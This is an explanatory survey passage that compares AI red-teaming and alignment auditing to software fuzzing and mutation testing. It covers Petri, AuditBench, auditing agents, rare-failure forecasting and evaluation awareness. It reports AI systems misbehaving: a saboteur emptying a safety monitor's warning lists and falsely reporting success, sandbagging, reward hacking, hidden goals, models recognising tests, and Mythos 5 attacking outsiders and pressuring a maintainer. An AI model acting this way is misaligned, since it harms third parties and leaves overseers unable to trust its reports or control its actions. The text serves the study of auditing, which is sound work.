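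Petri uses "seed" differently from AFL, where a seed is an actual input and its mutants differ from it by a few bytes. A Petri seed is an assignment for the auditor, so two audits with the same seed may have hardly a sentence in common. The auditor can also use replies that a template fuzzer would discard. For example, if the target refuses but mentions that it would need a manager's approval, the auditor can introduce a manager in the next message.

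This freedom makes audit results harder to compare, because they depend on the auditor as well as the target. *ANCHOR* (2026) presents an auditor that works with real command-line agents instead of simulated tools. Its audits of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 82.1 for harm and risk, compared with 13.0 for Petri's. Petri's score was still only 12.9 when it was given ANCHOR's tasks and a stronger model as auditor. Someone who saw only the Petri result would have thought the target fairly safe. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that even the same auditor can give different results if it has different background material, such as the code the target is working on.

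Nobody seems to have done for red-teaming what Groß did for V8, which would mean running a mutation-based tool and an auditing agent on the same model with equal budgets and comparing the distinct failures they find. The nearest experiments each cover part of the question. *AlphaPetri* combines the two approaches by evolving seed instructions for Petri through mutation and recombination. In a pilot on Kimi K2, 4 of 15 evolved seeds led to serious deception, compared with 5 of 15 seeds written by people. With so few seeds, the true rates could easily differ by a factor of two in either direction.

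*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) comes closer to comparing feedback with planning. It introduces U-Fuzz, which changes the questions put to an agent and the contents of the agent's long-term memory, and looks for cases where the agent misuses what it has stored. With a fixed number of runs, U-Fuzz found more unique failures than the other strategies on two benchmarks and four memory systems. Coverage guidance reached many stored memories but did not find correspondingly many failures. A language model's predictions of which mutants would fail were not always reliable, and feedback from actual runs was a better guide. But a model that picks from a list of mutants can't follow up on a reply as Petri's auditor can, so this result is not evidence against auditing agents in general.

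Any such contest also needs a fair measure of computation, since one turn by an auditor may take far more than one mutation. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) examines this problem for models that search for better computer programs. When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolutionary search beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons, and by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all concerned the same geometry problem. The experiment also had a problem with duplicates. In one run on a scheduling task, the 69 best programs all had different text but used the same trick to exploit the scoring program.

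## Testing the tests with planted faults

A red-teaming run may find 20 distinct failures, but nobody knows how many other weaknesses it missed. Testers of ordinary software have the same problem with bugs, and they partly get around it by planting faults. Because they know how many they planted, they can work out what share their tests detect.

### Mutants and the mutation score

The reasoning behind mutation testing goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). A mutant is a copy of the program with one small planted fault. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them gives a different result on it than on the original program. Otherwise, the mutant survives.

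*Lecture 2*, from a university course on software engineering, uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

`if a < b: return a`

`return b`

The table shows three mutants and what two possible tests do to them. The correct result is 1 in both tests.

| Change to the program | Test with a = 1, b = 2 | Test with a = 2, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| `a < b` becomes `a > b` | Returns 2, killed | Returns 2, killed |
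| First line deleted | Returns 2, killed | Returns 1, survives |
| `a < b` becomes `a <= b` | Returns 1, survives | Returns 1, survives |

No test can kill the last mutant. It takes a different route only when a and b are equal, and then it makes no difference which of them the function returns. Engineers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the calculation:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

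Suppose a tool makes 50 mutants, of which 5 are equivalent, and the tests kill 36. The score is 36 / (50 − 5) = 80%. Each of the nine non-equivalent survivors points to a missing test. For example, if the function's only test were a = 2, b = 1, the mutant without the first line would survive, and the engineer would see that no test has the smaller number first.

With the equivalent mutants left in, the score would be 36/50 = 72%, and no new test could raise it to 100%. No general procedure recognises every equivalent mutant, so somebody may have to examine all 14 survivors to find the five equivalent ones.

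The mutation score is a stricter measure than code coverage. A test that calls the function with a = 1, b = 2 without checking the result covers the first line but kills none of the three mutants.

### Nearly correct programs and coupled faults

Real bugs are often bigger than a swapped operator, so the method depends on two assumptions. The first, which Budd, DeMillo and colleagues state in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, is that a competent programmer who understands the task will write a program close to a correct one, even if it has faults. The second, the coupling hypothesis, is that tests that detect simple faults will also detect more complex ones, though DeMillo and colleagues claimed this only for "many cases".

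The shop program from the section on coverage shows why the coupling hypothesis is plausible. For a price of 20 and a discount of 5, the program should return 15. A test that checks this kills the mutant that adds the discount, because the mutant returns 25. The same test would also expose the error of a programmer who misunderstood the task and treated the discount as a percentage, because that program would return 19.

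The hypothesis is less convincing for code that somebody forgot to write, such as the shop program's missing check for discounts larger than the price. Every non-equivalent mutant made by swapping an operator in the program's two lines also gives a wrong result for some smaller discount, so a tester could kill them all without trying a discount larger than the price. The mutation score would be 100%, but the program could still produce a negative price.

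Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real faults from five open-source programs totaling 321,000 lines of code, using both developer-written and tool-generated tests. Test suites that killed more mutants were also more likely to detect the real fault, even after controlling for code coverage. For 73% of the faults, the tests that exposed the fault also killed mutants that the other tests had missed. The remaining faults included wrong algorithms and code that should not have been there, which small changes don't imitate.

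Mutants are therefore a reasonable stand-in for most real faults in ordinary programs, but not every kind of planted fault is. Andrews (2005) also found that mutants resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. In fuzzing, planted bugs have instead proved easier to find than real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) examined LAVA, a tool that plants bugs in programs so that researchers can compare fuzzers. Coverage-guided fuzzers found LAVA's bugs with simple aids, such as a dictionary or a compiler setting that splits one long comparison into several short ones. In the same experiments, the fuzzers failed to find the real bugs that earlier studies had reported, despite having similar resources.

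### Mutants of neural networks

A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from its training, so a tester can plant a fault in the training data, the training program, or the finished network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *DeepMutation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried all three on small image classifiers. Eight of their operators changed the data or the program, for instance by mislabelling images, removing images or deleting a layer. Eight more changed the trained network, with changes such as adding noise to weights or swapping two neurons.

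Ma and colleagues found that a high score on the ordinary mutation measure was too easy to get, because a single misclassified image kills a mutant and a set of thousands of images nearly always contains one. They therefore counted the classes in which each mutant made errors. With ten digit classes and two mutants, a test set that exposes errors on seven digits in one mutant and three in the other scores (7 + 3) / (2 × 10) = 50%.

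Sets of images drawn evenly from all ten classes scored higher than sets that came mostly from one class, as expected. But these sets differed so much that a tester would hardly need mutants to choose between them. Ma and colleagues also say they did not intend their operators to simulate human mistakes, so a good score is weak evidence that a test set would detect a real mistake.

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, started from real mistakes instead. They derived 35 operators from three existing studies of faults in deep learning, which were based on programmers' forum posts, bug reports and interviews. Their tool implements 24 of them, including mislabelled data, unbalanced data and a learning rate that is too low. They left out mistakes that crash the program, since any test would detect those.

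Training is partly random, so two networks trained from the same code classify some images differently even without a planted fault. DeepCrime therefore trains the original and the mutant 20 times each. It counts the mutant as killed only if the difference in their test-set accuracies is larger than chance would explain and is not negligible.

Many of these faults can also vary in strength. In an example from Humbatova and colleagues, the planted fault removes up to 99% of the training data. Running the model on the training images detects any deletion above 5%, while running it on the test images detects only deletions above 25%. The test set therefore scores (99 − 25) / (99 − 5) = 79%.

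Changing weights directly takes far less compute because it needs no retraining, but it tends to produce poor mutants. Altering one weight among hundreds of thousands usually has no visible effect, so the mutant is practically equivalent to the original network. Larger changes often damage the network so badly that any test kills the mutant. The results also vary a lot. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MuFF*, twice applied a neuron-inverting operator to the same digit classifier and got two mutants whose accuracies differed by 44 percentage points.

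Such mutants can't distinguish good tests from bad ones. Kim and colleagues compared a full set of digit images with a weakened set that left out the images the network classified with low confidence. On mutants with shuffled weights, the weakened set scored only 0.3% lower. Their own mutation operators shrink a few weights gradually to find the smallest reduction that the training images can detect. On average, these mutants distinguished strong tests from weak ones better than DeepCrime's did, and took about a sixtieth of the time to make.

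That still doesn't make them realistic. Nobody writes weights by hand, so a changed weight doesn't correspond to any mistake a programmer could make, and the assumption about competent programmers doesn't apply. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) tested the coupling hypothesis for networks by comparing mutants with real bugs from public collections. One measure was the percentage of inputs killing a mutant that also expose the real fault. If ten images kill a mutant and eight of them expose the fault, the score is 80%. But if 40 images expose the fault in total, only 8 of the 42 images that reveal either the mutant or the fault reveal both, so the study measured this overlap too. Faults planted before training were closer to real ones on both measures than changes to the finished network were.

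### Models with a planted habit

Researchers also plant faults in language models, mostly through training. They train an existing model further until it has a hidden goal or an odd habit, then see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. The altered model is the mutant, and the human or automated auditor takes the place of the tests.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an exercise, called an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores a language model's replies during training, and to keep this goal secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal.

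Human teams can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a language-model agent that played it repeatedly. The agent could chat with the target, search its training data and inspect its activations. In one run it suspected from the activations that the target recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by chatting. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Agents often stuck to their first guess, so the team ran many in parallel and pooled the findings, which raised the rate to 42%. That figure may be too high, since the team had used this game while developing the agent. Another agent, built for broad red-teaming, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

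### AuditBench

One planted goal can't show which auditing tools work in general, just as one mutant can't show whether a test suite is good. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They chose 14 habits to plant in them, such as flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or answering an impossible programming problem with code that handles only the test cases.

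Each habit occurs in four models, which differ in how the team planted and concealed it. Half of the models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the habit, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half were trained on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the habit. Further training taught every model not to confess. One version of this training only showed the model evasive replies to imitate, while the other also penalised confessions. The team checked that every model showed its habit more strongly than the original Llama did. The check matters because a model that had not learned the habit would be like an equivalent mutant, with no fault to find.

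The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the habit, and a judge decided whether any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| Tools besides ordinary chat | Habit found |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the target to continue, many prompts | 58.0% |
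| Target writes the user's next message, many prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixed opening words for the target's reply, many prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three methods, agent writes the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of audits by Petri | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to write a large and varied set of prompts. Without the helper, the same methods were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the target continue raw text, it never did so. Some tools made the agent perform worse. For example, steering the activations towards honesty made targets admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

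The overall rates also average over large differences between habits. With Petri's summaries, the agent recognised models that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it recognised models with an excessive concern for animals in 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without them. Petri's standard seed instructions concentrate on high-stakes sabotage, so the agent tended to follow up the possible problems Petri had flagged and explore less on its own.

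In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later tried a different kind of tool on the same 56 models. They planted known habits in several hundred other models and trained one small add-on that makes any of them describe its own habit when asked. The auditing agent found 59% of AuditBench's habits with the add-on, against 53% with the next-best tool in their comparison. The lead over the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for their best tool is negligible.

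### What the score leaves out

The method of planting affected the results as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned its habits from documents and had not been penalised for confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the same 14 habits from conversations and had been penalised for confessing.

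The best tool, which had the target continue raw text, shows this most clearly. It revealed the habit in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Since the overall rate was 58.0%, the average for the two groups trained on conversations must have been about 31%. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own habit may reproduce one of them, so part of the tool's success probably comes from the planting method. A developer who tested the tool only on such models would greatly overestimate how well it works on others.

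The scoring is also generous, because nine wrong guesses don't lower the agent's score. A mutation tester starts from tests that the original program passes, so false alarms on a sound program don't arise. But every model in AuditBench has a planted habit, and an agent that suspected every model of everything could do well.

For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work and included two versions without this training. When one saboteur had to repair a crashed safety monitor, for instance, it emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was solved. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs had two hours to study the results of an automated audit with Petri, and classified all five correctly. The chance of doing this by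 flipping a coin for each model is 1 in 32.

The automated audit by itself pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but the evidence disappeared in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The task was harder than usual because the two innocent models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

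### Is there a coupling hypothesis for habits?

Applied to language models, the coupling hypothesis would be that tools that find planted habits also find those that ordinary training produces by accident. Just and colleagues could test the original hypothesis because developers had already found and fixed hundreds of real bugs. A similar test for language models would need a collection of confirmed, unplanted failures. Researchers could then check whether the tools that score best on planted habits also find the most unplanted failures. Nobody seems to have done this, so the evidence is indirect.

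Shenoy and colleagues come closest to testing whether success with simple faults carries over to complex ones. They applied their add-on to a replica of the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game, which had 52 biases that all served one hidden goal. Its answers to 100 general questions disclosed 16 of the biases, compared with two without the add-on, but never mentioned the goal. The add-on had been trained on models with one habit each, and here too it revealed only individual habits.

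Planted habits are probably easier to find than accidental ones, because training on a narrow subject leaves traces throughout the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models trained this way. They ran unrelated web text through each model before and after the extra training, and averaged the difference between the activations at the first few words. Adding this difference back while the model wrote made it produce text like its training material. A model trained to express a love of cats offered "cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An agent with access to these differences identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model. Mixing ordinary text into the training material mostly removed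 the traces, which suggests that habits acquired in broad training would not leave them.

Planted habits can have simpler giveaways that accidental habits would not have. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents that asserted false facts. Asking such a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often brought out the planted one, because of quirks in the documents.

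Shenoy and colleagues also tested habits that were already in the model from which they developed the add-on. For two of AuditBench's habits, the models then described the habit in 8% and 10% of their answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the habit was added later. The habits were still planted, but the drop suggests that a tool that learns to report recent changes is less useful for finding what was already there.

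Other evidence suggests that planted habits can be harder to find than accidental ones. Researchers usually train the model to hide planted habits, while an accidental habit such as flattery may show up in everyday replies. People can also plant faults specifically to defeat auditors, which may be why Andrews found hand-planted bugs so hard to detect. In a 2025 game about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability, one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to identify them. Ten detection methods could not reliably identify the sandbagging models. Shenoy and colleagues later got a partial signal from the same models, which mentioned something like sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't sandbag.

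Accidental failures can also be hard to find. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* compares ordinary audits of two Claude models, neither with planted faults, with more realistic audits that start from the same seed instructions. In the ordinary audits, the auditor mostly made blunt requests, which the target refused however the auditor rephrased them. In the realistic audits, the auditor hid the harmful part inside routine work or built up to it slowly. The number of conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along to a worrying degree rose from 4 to 19, often after the model had noted the problem in its reasoning. With Claude Opus 4.8, the number with serious misreporting during long tasks rose from 5 to 14. The ordinary audits had missed most of this behaviour. Because the total number of faults is unknown, nobody can say how much the realistic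 audits missed.

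## What a test run without failures shows

The tester has to stop at some point, however many failures an audit finds. AFL has no rule for when to stop, so it runs until somebody stops it. If the last tests all passed, the developer still needs to know how often the target could fail in use.

### Three divided by the number of tests

If a model fails on a share p of all prompts and a tester draws n prompts at random, the chance that none of them causes a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, this chance is about e⁻³, or 5%, and it is smaller for any larger p. After n tests without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

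After 3,000 clean prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. The true rate could be zero, but a rate just under 0.1% would produce almost 10,000 failures in ten million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million requires three million clean tests. At AFL's speed of 80,000 runs a minute, that takes less than 40 minutes. At the 1.5 seconds per attempt that Gohil measured on GPT-3.5, it takes 52 days unless many attempts run in parallel. A full RoleFUZZER campaign has only 240 conversations, so even if none of them produced a failure, the limit would be 1.25%.

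The calculation also holds only if the oracle catches every failure. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier caught 27 of 48 successful attacks. With an oracle with that detection rate, 3,000 clean verdicts are equivalent to about 1,700 clean tests, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.18%.

### Kinds of behaviour as species

The 3/n limit depends only on the number of tests, but the tester also knows how varied the results were. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses this information by treating fuzzing like an ecologist's survey, in which the animals caught so far help estimate how many species have not been caught yet. Each input is a catch, and its species is whatever the tester wants to count, such as the branches of code it ran. One input can belong to several species.

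The quantity of interest is the discovery probability, the chance that the next input shows a species nobody has seen yet. A formula that Alan Turing developed while breaking the Enigma codes estimates it:

discovery probability ≈ species seen exactly once / number of tests

If five kinds of behaviour have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 tests, the estimated chance that the next test will show a new kind is 5/10,000 = 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If any one of the 10,000 tests had come last, it would have shown a new kind only if no other test showed the same kind, which is true of just five tests.

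The tester could use this estimate to decide when to stop. With 800 species seen once, the next test has an 8% chance of showing something new and is probably worth running. If the chance were 0.05%, the tester might stop. Some coverage measures are hard to interpret because their maximum is unknown, but this estimate doesn't require the total number of species.

According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if no error has appeared so far, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. The first error would be a new species, so it can't be more likely than a new species of any kind. In the example, however, the 3/n limit for the same 10,000 tests is 0.03%, which is lower than the species estimate of 0.05% and already allows for chance. The species estimate is more useful once a run has found some failures, because the 3/n limit no longer applies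 and the tester wants to know whether other kinds remain.

The estimate can also be far too low. Ten thousand random tests would take each of the shop program's two routes, with and without a discount, thousands of times. If the tester counted routes as species, the estimate would be zero, even if no test had used a discount larger than the price.

For a language model, the estimate depends on what counts as one kind of behaviour. If every different wording counts as its own kind, nearly all of 10,000 replies are unique and the estimate is close to 100%. If the tester sorts the same replies into 20 broad subjects, the estimate is probably zero. A tester can still compare two runs that use the same grouping, but the percentage means little by itself.

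### The price of the next vulnerability

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly the effort needed to make new discoveries grows. Their experiments covered almost 300 open-source programs and took more than four years of processor time. They ran LibFuzzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer from Google, on most of the programs for six hours at a time. Each program in one group of 25 had at least one known vulnerability, so they could count vulnerabilities as well as measure coverage. They also ran AFL on six programs for 96 hours, and on one of these, libxml2, for 90 days.

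To estimate the effect of adding machines, the researchers rescaled their recorded times. A crash after 64 minutes on one machine counted as a crash after one minute on 64 machines. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead, so a real discovery would take more machine time.

Each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of new vulnerabilities found. But adding machines found the same vulnerabilities much faster. The vulnerabilities LibFuzzer found in the 25 programs in 5 hours and 40 minutes on one machine would take less than a minute to find on 512.

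Böhme and Falk illustrate this with an imaginary case in which Google goes from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million and finds five new critical bugs. After Google has fixed them, an attacker would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find about five more. An attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google, could expect 5 × log 2 / log 100 = 0.75 bugs. (The paper gives a 15% chance of finding one, apparently because it leaves out the multiplication by five.)

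The reason is that some vulnerabilities are much rarer than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers the most common vulnerability, one in 2,000 the second, one in 4,000 the third, and so on. A fuzzer will probably find the first within a few thousand inputs, but each later one takes about twice as many inputs as the one before, so the twenty-first takes about a billion. Böhme and Falk point out that their law would not hold if all vulnerabilities were equally rare or if only one were left.

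Some programs did not follow the law. For three of the six programs tested with AFL, the number of new seeds did not keep rising steadily even with exponentially more machines. On Wireshark, a network analyser, 64 machines achieved no more coverage in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, by contrast, coverage suddenly rose and then kept rising at a new steady rate, so a curve that has levelled off doesn't prove there is nothing left to find.

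The amount of testing needed to find a bug also depends on the fuzzer, as several security researchers told Böhme and Falk. For example, coverage guidance shortened the search for `bad!` about a millionfold. A long run without failures using one tool is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker with a better tool would find.

The same mathematics applies to prompts if the tester draws them at random and some kinds of failure are far rarer than others. Böhme and Falk studied only ordinary programs, so their data can't show whether language model failures are distributed in the same way.

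### Forecasting rare replies

Testers can estimate how likely a language model is to fail on a given prompt, which is information that crashes don't provide. A program usually either crashes on an input or doesn't, but a model that refuses a prompt 100 times may still answer it once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of such an answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the elicitation probabilities in a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest one in a much larger sample.

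In a sample of 1,000 prompts, none of which has produced a harmful reply, the top 1% might have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the single worst prompt (the top 0.1%) might have 10⁻⁴. Between these two levels, prompts become ten times rarer and the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast assumes that the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each further factor of ten.

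| Number of prompts | Expected probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ = 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ = 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ = 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ = 1.7% |

In practice, Jones and colleagues use the ten worst prompts in the sample instead of two points. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and extend the line. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a straight line, but only if higher probabilities become rarer in a particular way.

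For the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The team tested these prompts on two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. To save time, it calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence after each prompt instead of having the models write responses.

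The forecasts fitted a straight line to the ten worst prompts in samples of 100 to 1,000 to predict how bad the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by much more, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line.

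A fixed sentence poorly represents harmful replies in general, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the team therefore sampled 100 or 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword that indicated a harmful reply. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its tries.

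Small chances of a harmful reply add up over many prompts, just as they do over many tries with one prompt, so the worst prompt isn't the only danger. If 100,000 people each send a prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the total risk could be high even when no single prompt was very likely to produce a harmful reply.

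They also used the forecasts to choose between two red-teaming models, a cheap one that could write many prompts and an expensive one that wrote better ones. Choices based on the forecasts were right in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often the right one. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast-based choices were right 79% of the time.

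Measuring an elicitation probability of one in a million by plain repetition takes millions of tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer samples, importance sampling, which Jones and colleagues had suggested as a next step. The tester steers a copy of the model towards harmful replies, samples from the copy, and corrects for the steering. Suppose the original writes a certain reply with a probability of one in a million and the copy writes it one time in ten. Each appearance then counts as 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001 of a reply. In 1,000 samples the reply appears about 100 times, which gives 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000 = 0.000001, the original probability. The method can miss harmful replies that the steered copy hardly ever writes.

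### Prompts that the tester did not draw

All of these methods treat the tests as a random sample of what will happen later. Jones and colleagues drew their small and large samples from the same source, made the large one at most 1,000 times the size of the small one, and studied only attackers who don't adapt to the model's replies.

Real users' prompts may be quite different from the tester's. Suppose all 3,000 clean prompts were opening messages, but 2% of real uses are conversations of more than 50 turns, and the model fails in one of every 100 such conversations. Ten million uses would include 200,000 long conversations and about 2,000 failures. The tester could send a million more opening messages without seeing any of these failures. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the sample from past use or from a small trial release. That should help with ordinary users, though they may start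 to use the model in new ways once it improves.

Attackers are a harder case, because they look for the rare prompts that work and then share them. Even if a jailbreak has a one-in-a-million chance of turning up in ordinary use, an attacker who knows it can use it every time.

The tester could search for failures too, but then the tests are no longer independent. Suppose a fuzzer makes 1,000 prompts by rewording ten templates, and the rewordings of each template either all make the model fail or none do. The run then amounts to ten tests, so a run without failures would only show that fewer than about 26% of such templates make the model fail. (For so few tests, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is more accurate than 3/n.) The species estimate has a similar problem with AFL, which changes its chances of finding each species whenever it adds a seed. Böhme and Falk limited their mathematical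 explanation to fuzzers without feedback for this reason.

A search that finds no failures may still be better evidence than a random sample that contains none, because the search was designed to find them. But nobody can convert that result into a failure rate. As Jones and colleagues note, a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and it can miss common ones if it changes the wrong part of the input.

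The limit also applies only to the version tested. Further training can change behaviour unrelated to the new examples, so strictly speaking, the count goes back to zero after every update. The developer can run the same 3,000 prompts again, but if any of them were in the new training data, a clean result will make the model look safer than it is.

### When the target recognises the test

A program seldom behaves differently because somebody is testing it. The best-known exception is the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which fully controlled emissions only when it detected an official test. A language model can detect a test without being programmed to, since test prompts often look artificial.

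The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, faced this problem after an incident in July 2026. During a hacking exercise with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI published its own follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), in October.

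Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking exercises, ran them through Petri, and recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The technical details are in their accompanying report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
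| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models seem to have improved a lot after Mythos 5. A rate of 0.3% suggests at least 300 runs per model, and 300 independent runs without a failure would put Opus 5.5's failure rate below 1%. But Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

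The clean result for GPT-5.5 has a different weakness. When the model didn't go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

Suspecting that a test is fake can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that believes its victims are imaginary may attack more readily than it would in a real network. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but their frequency is a poor guide to what the model would do outside the test.

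Tests that only ask a model questions can also miss failures. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked whether an attack would harm a real person. But when it continued the task instead, it went on with the attack in every sample. A tester who relied on the questions would have recorded almost no failures.

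If a model sometimes recognises that it is being tested, the 3/n limit is weaker, and a tester who knows how often this happens can easily calculate by how much. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the tests, never fails in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean prompts count, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognises every test, the run sets no limit on the failure rate in real use.

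It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that shifted the activations of Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, an open model, towards the pattern associated with recognising a test. The measured rate of self-preservation fell from 56.7% to 39.9%. Shifting the activations the other way barely changed the rate, which should have risen if the model had already been behaving better because it recognised the test. So recognition can make a model look considerably safer, but it had probably not distorted this model's original result. Only 0.8% of the original answers contained words that suggested awareness of a test, so there was little awareness to suppress.

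Other evidence is mixed. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused more often when they mentioned being tested, whether they suspected a safety test or an ability test. This is only a correlation, and a suspicious-looking prompt could cause both the refusal and the comment about being tested. In another experiment, researchers added such comments to open models' reasoning or removed them, and the answers changed little.

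Counting models' remarks about being tested probably underestimates how often they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of recognition in the activations of all six models it examined, but their writing revealed only part of it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then removed from the models' reasoning every remark about testing that they could detect. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65 points more often. The 2% for Mythos 5 may also be too low. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned a test of alignment.

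A developer can avoid part of the problem by continuing to count after release, when the prompts come from real users. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during use and forecasting how long the model can run before a failure becomes likely. Even then, some models suspect that they are in a simulation, and the developer still needs an oracle that detects failures. In an earlier incident at Anthropic, Mythos 5 also reasoned that its targets were simulated. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the attack, because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate.
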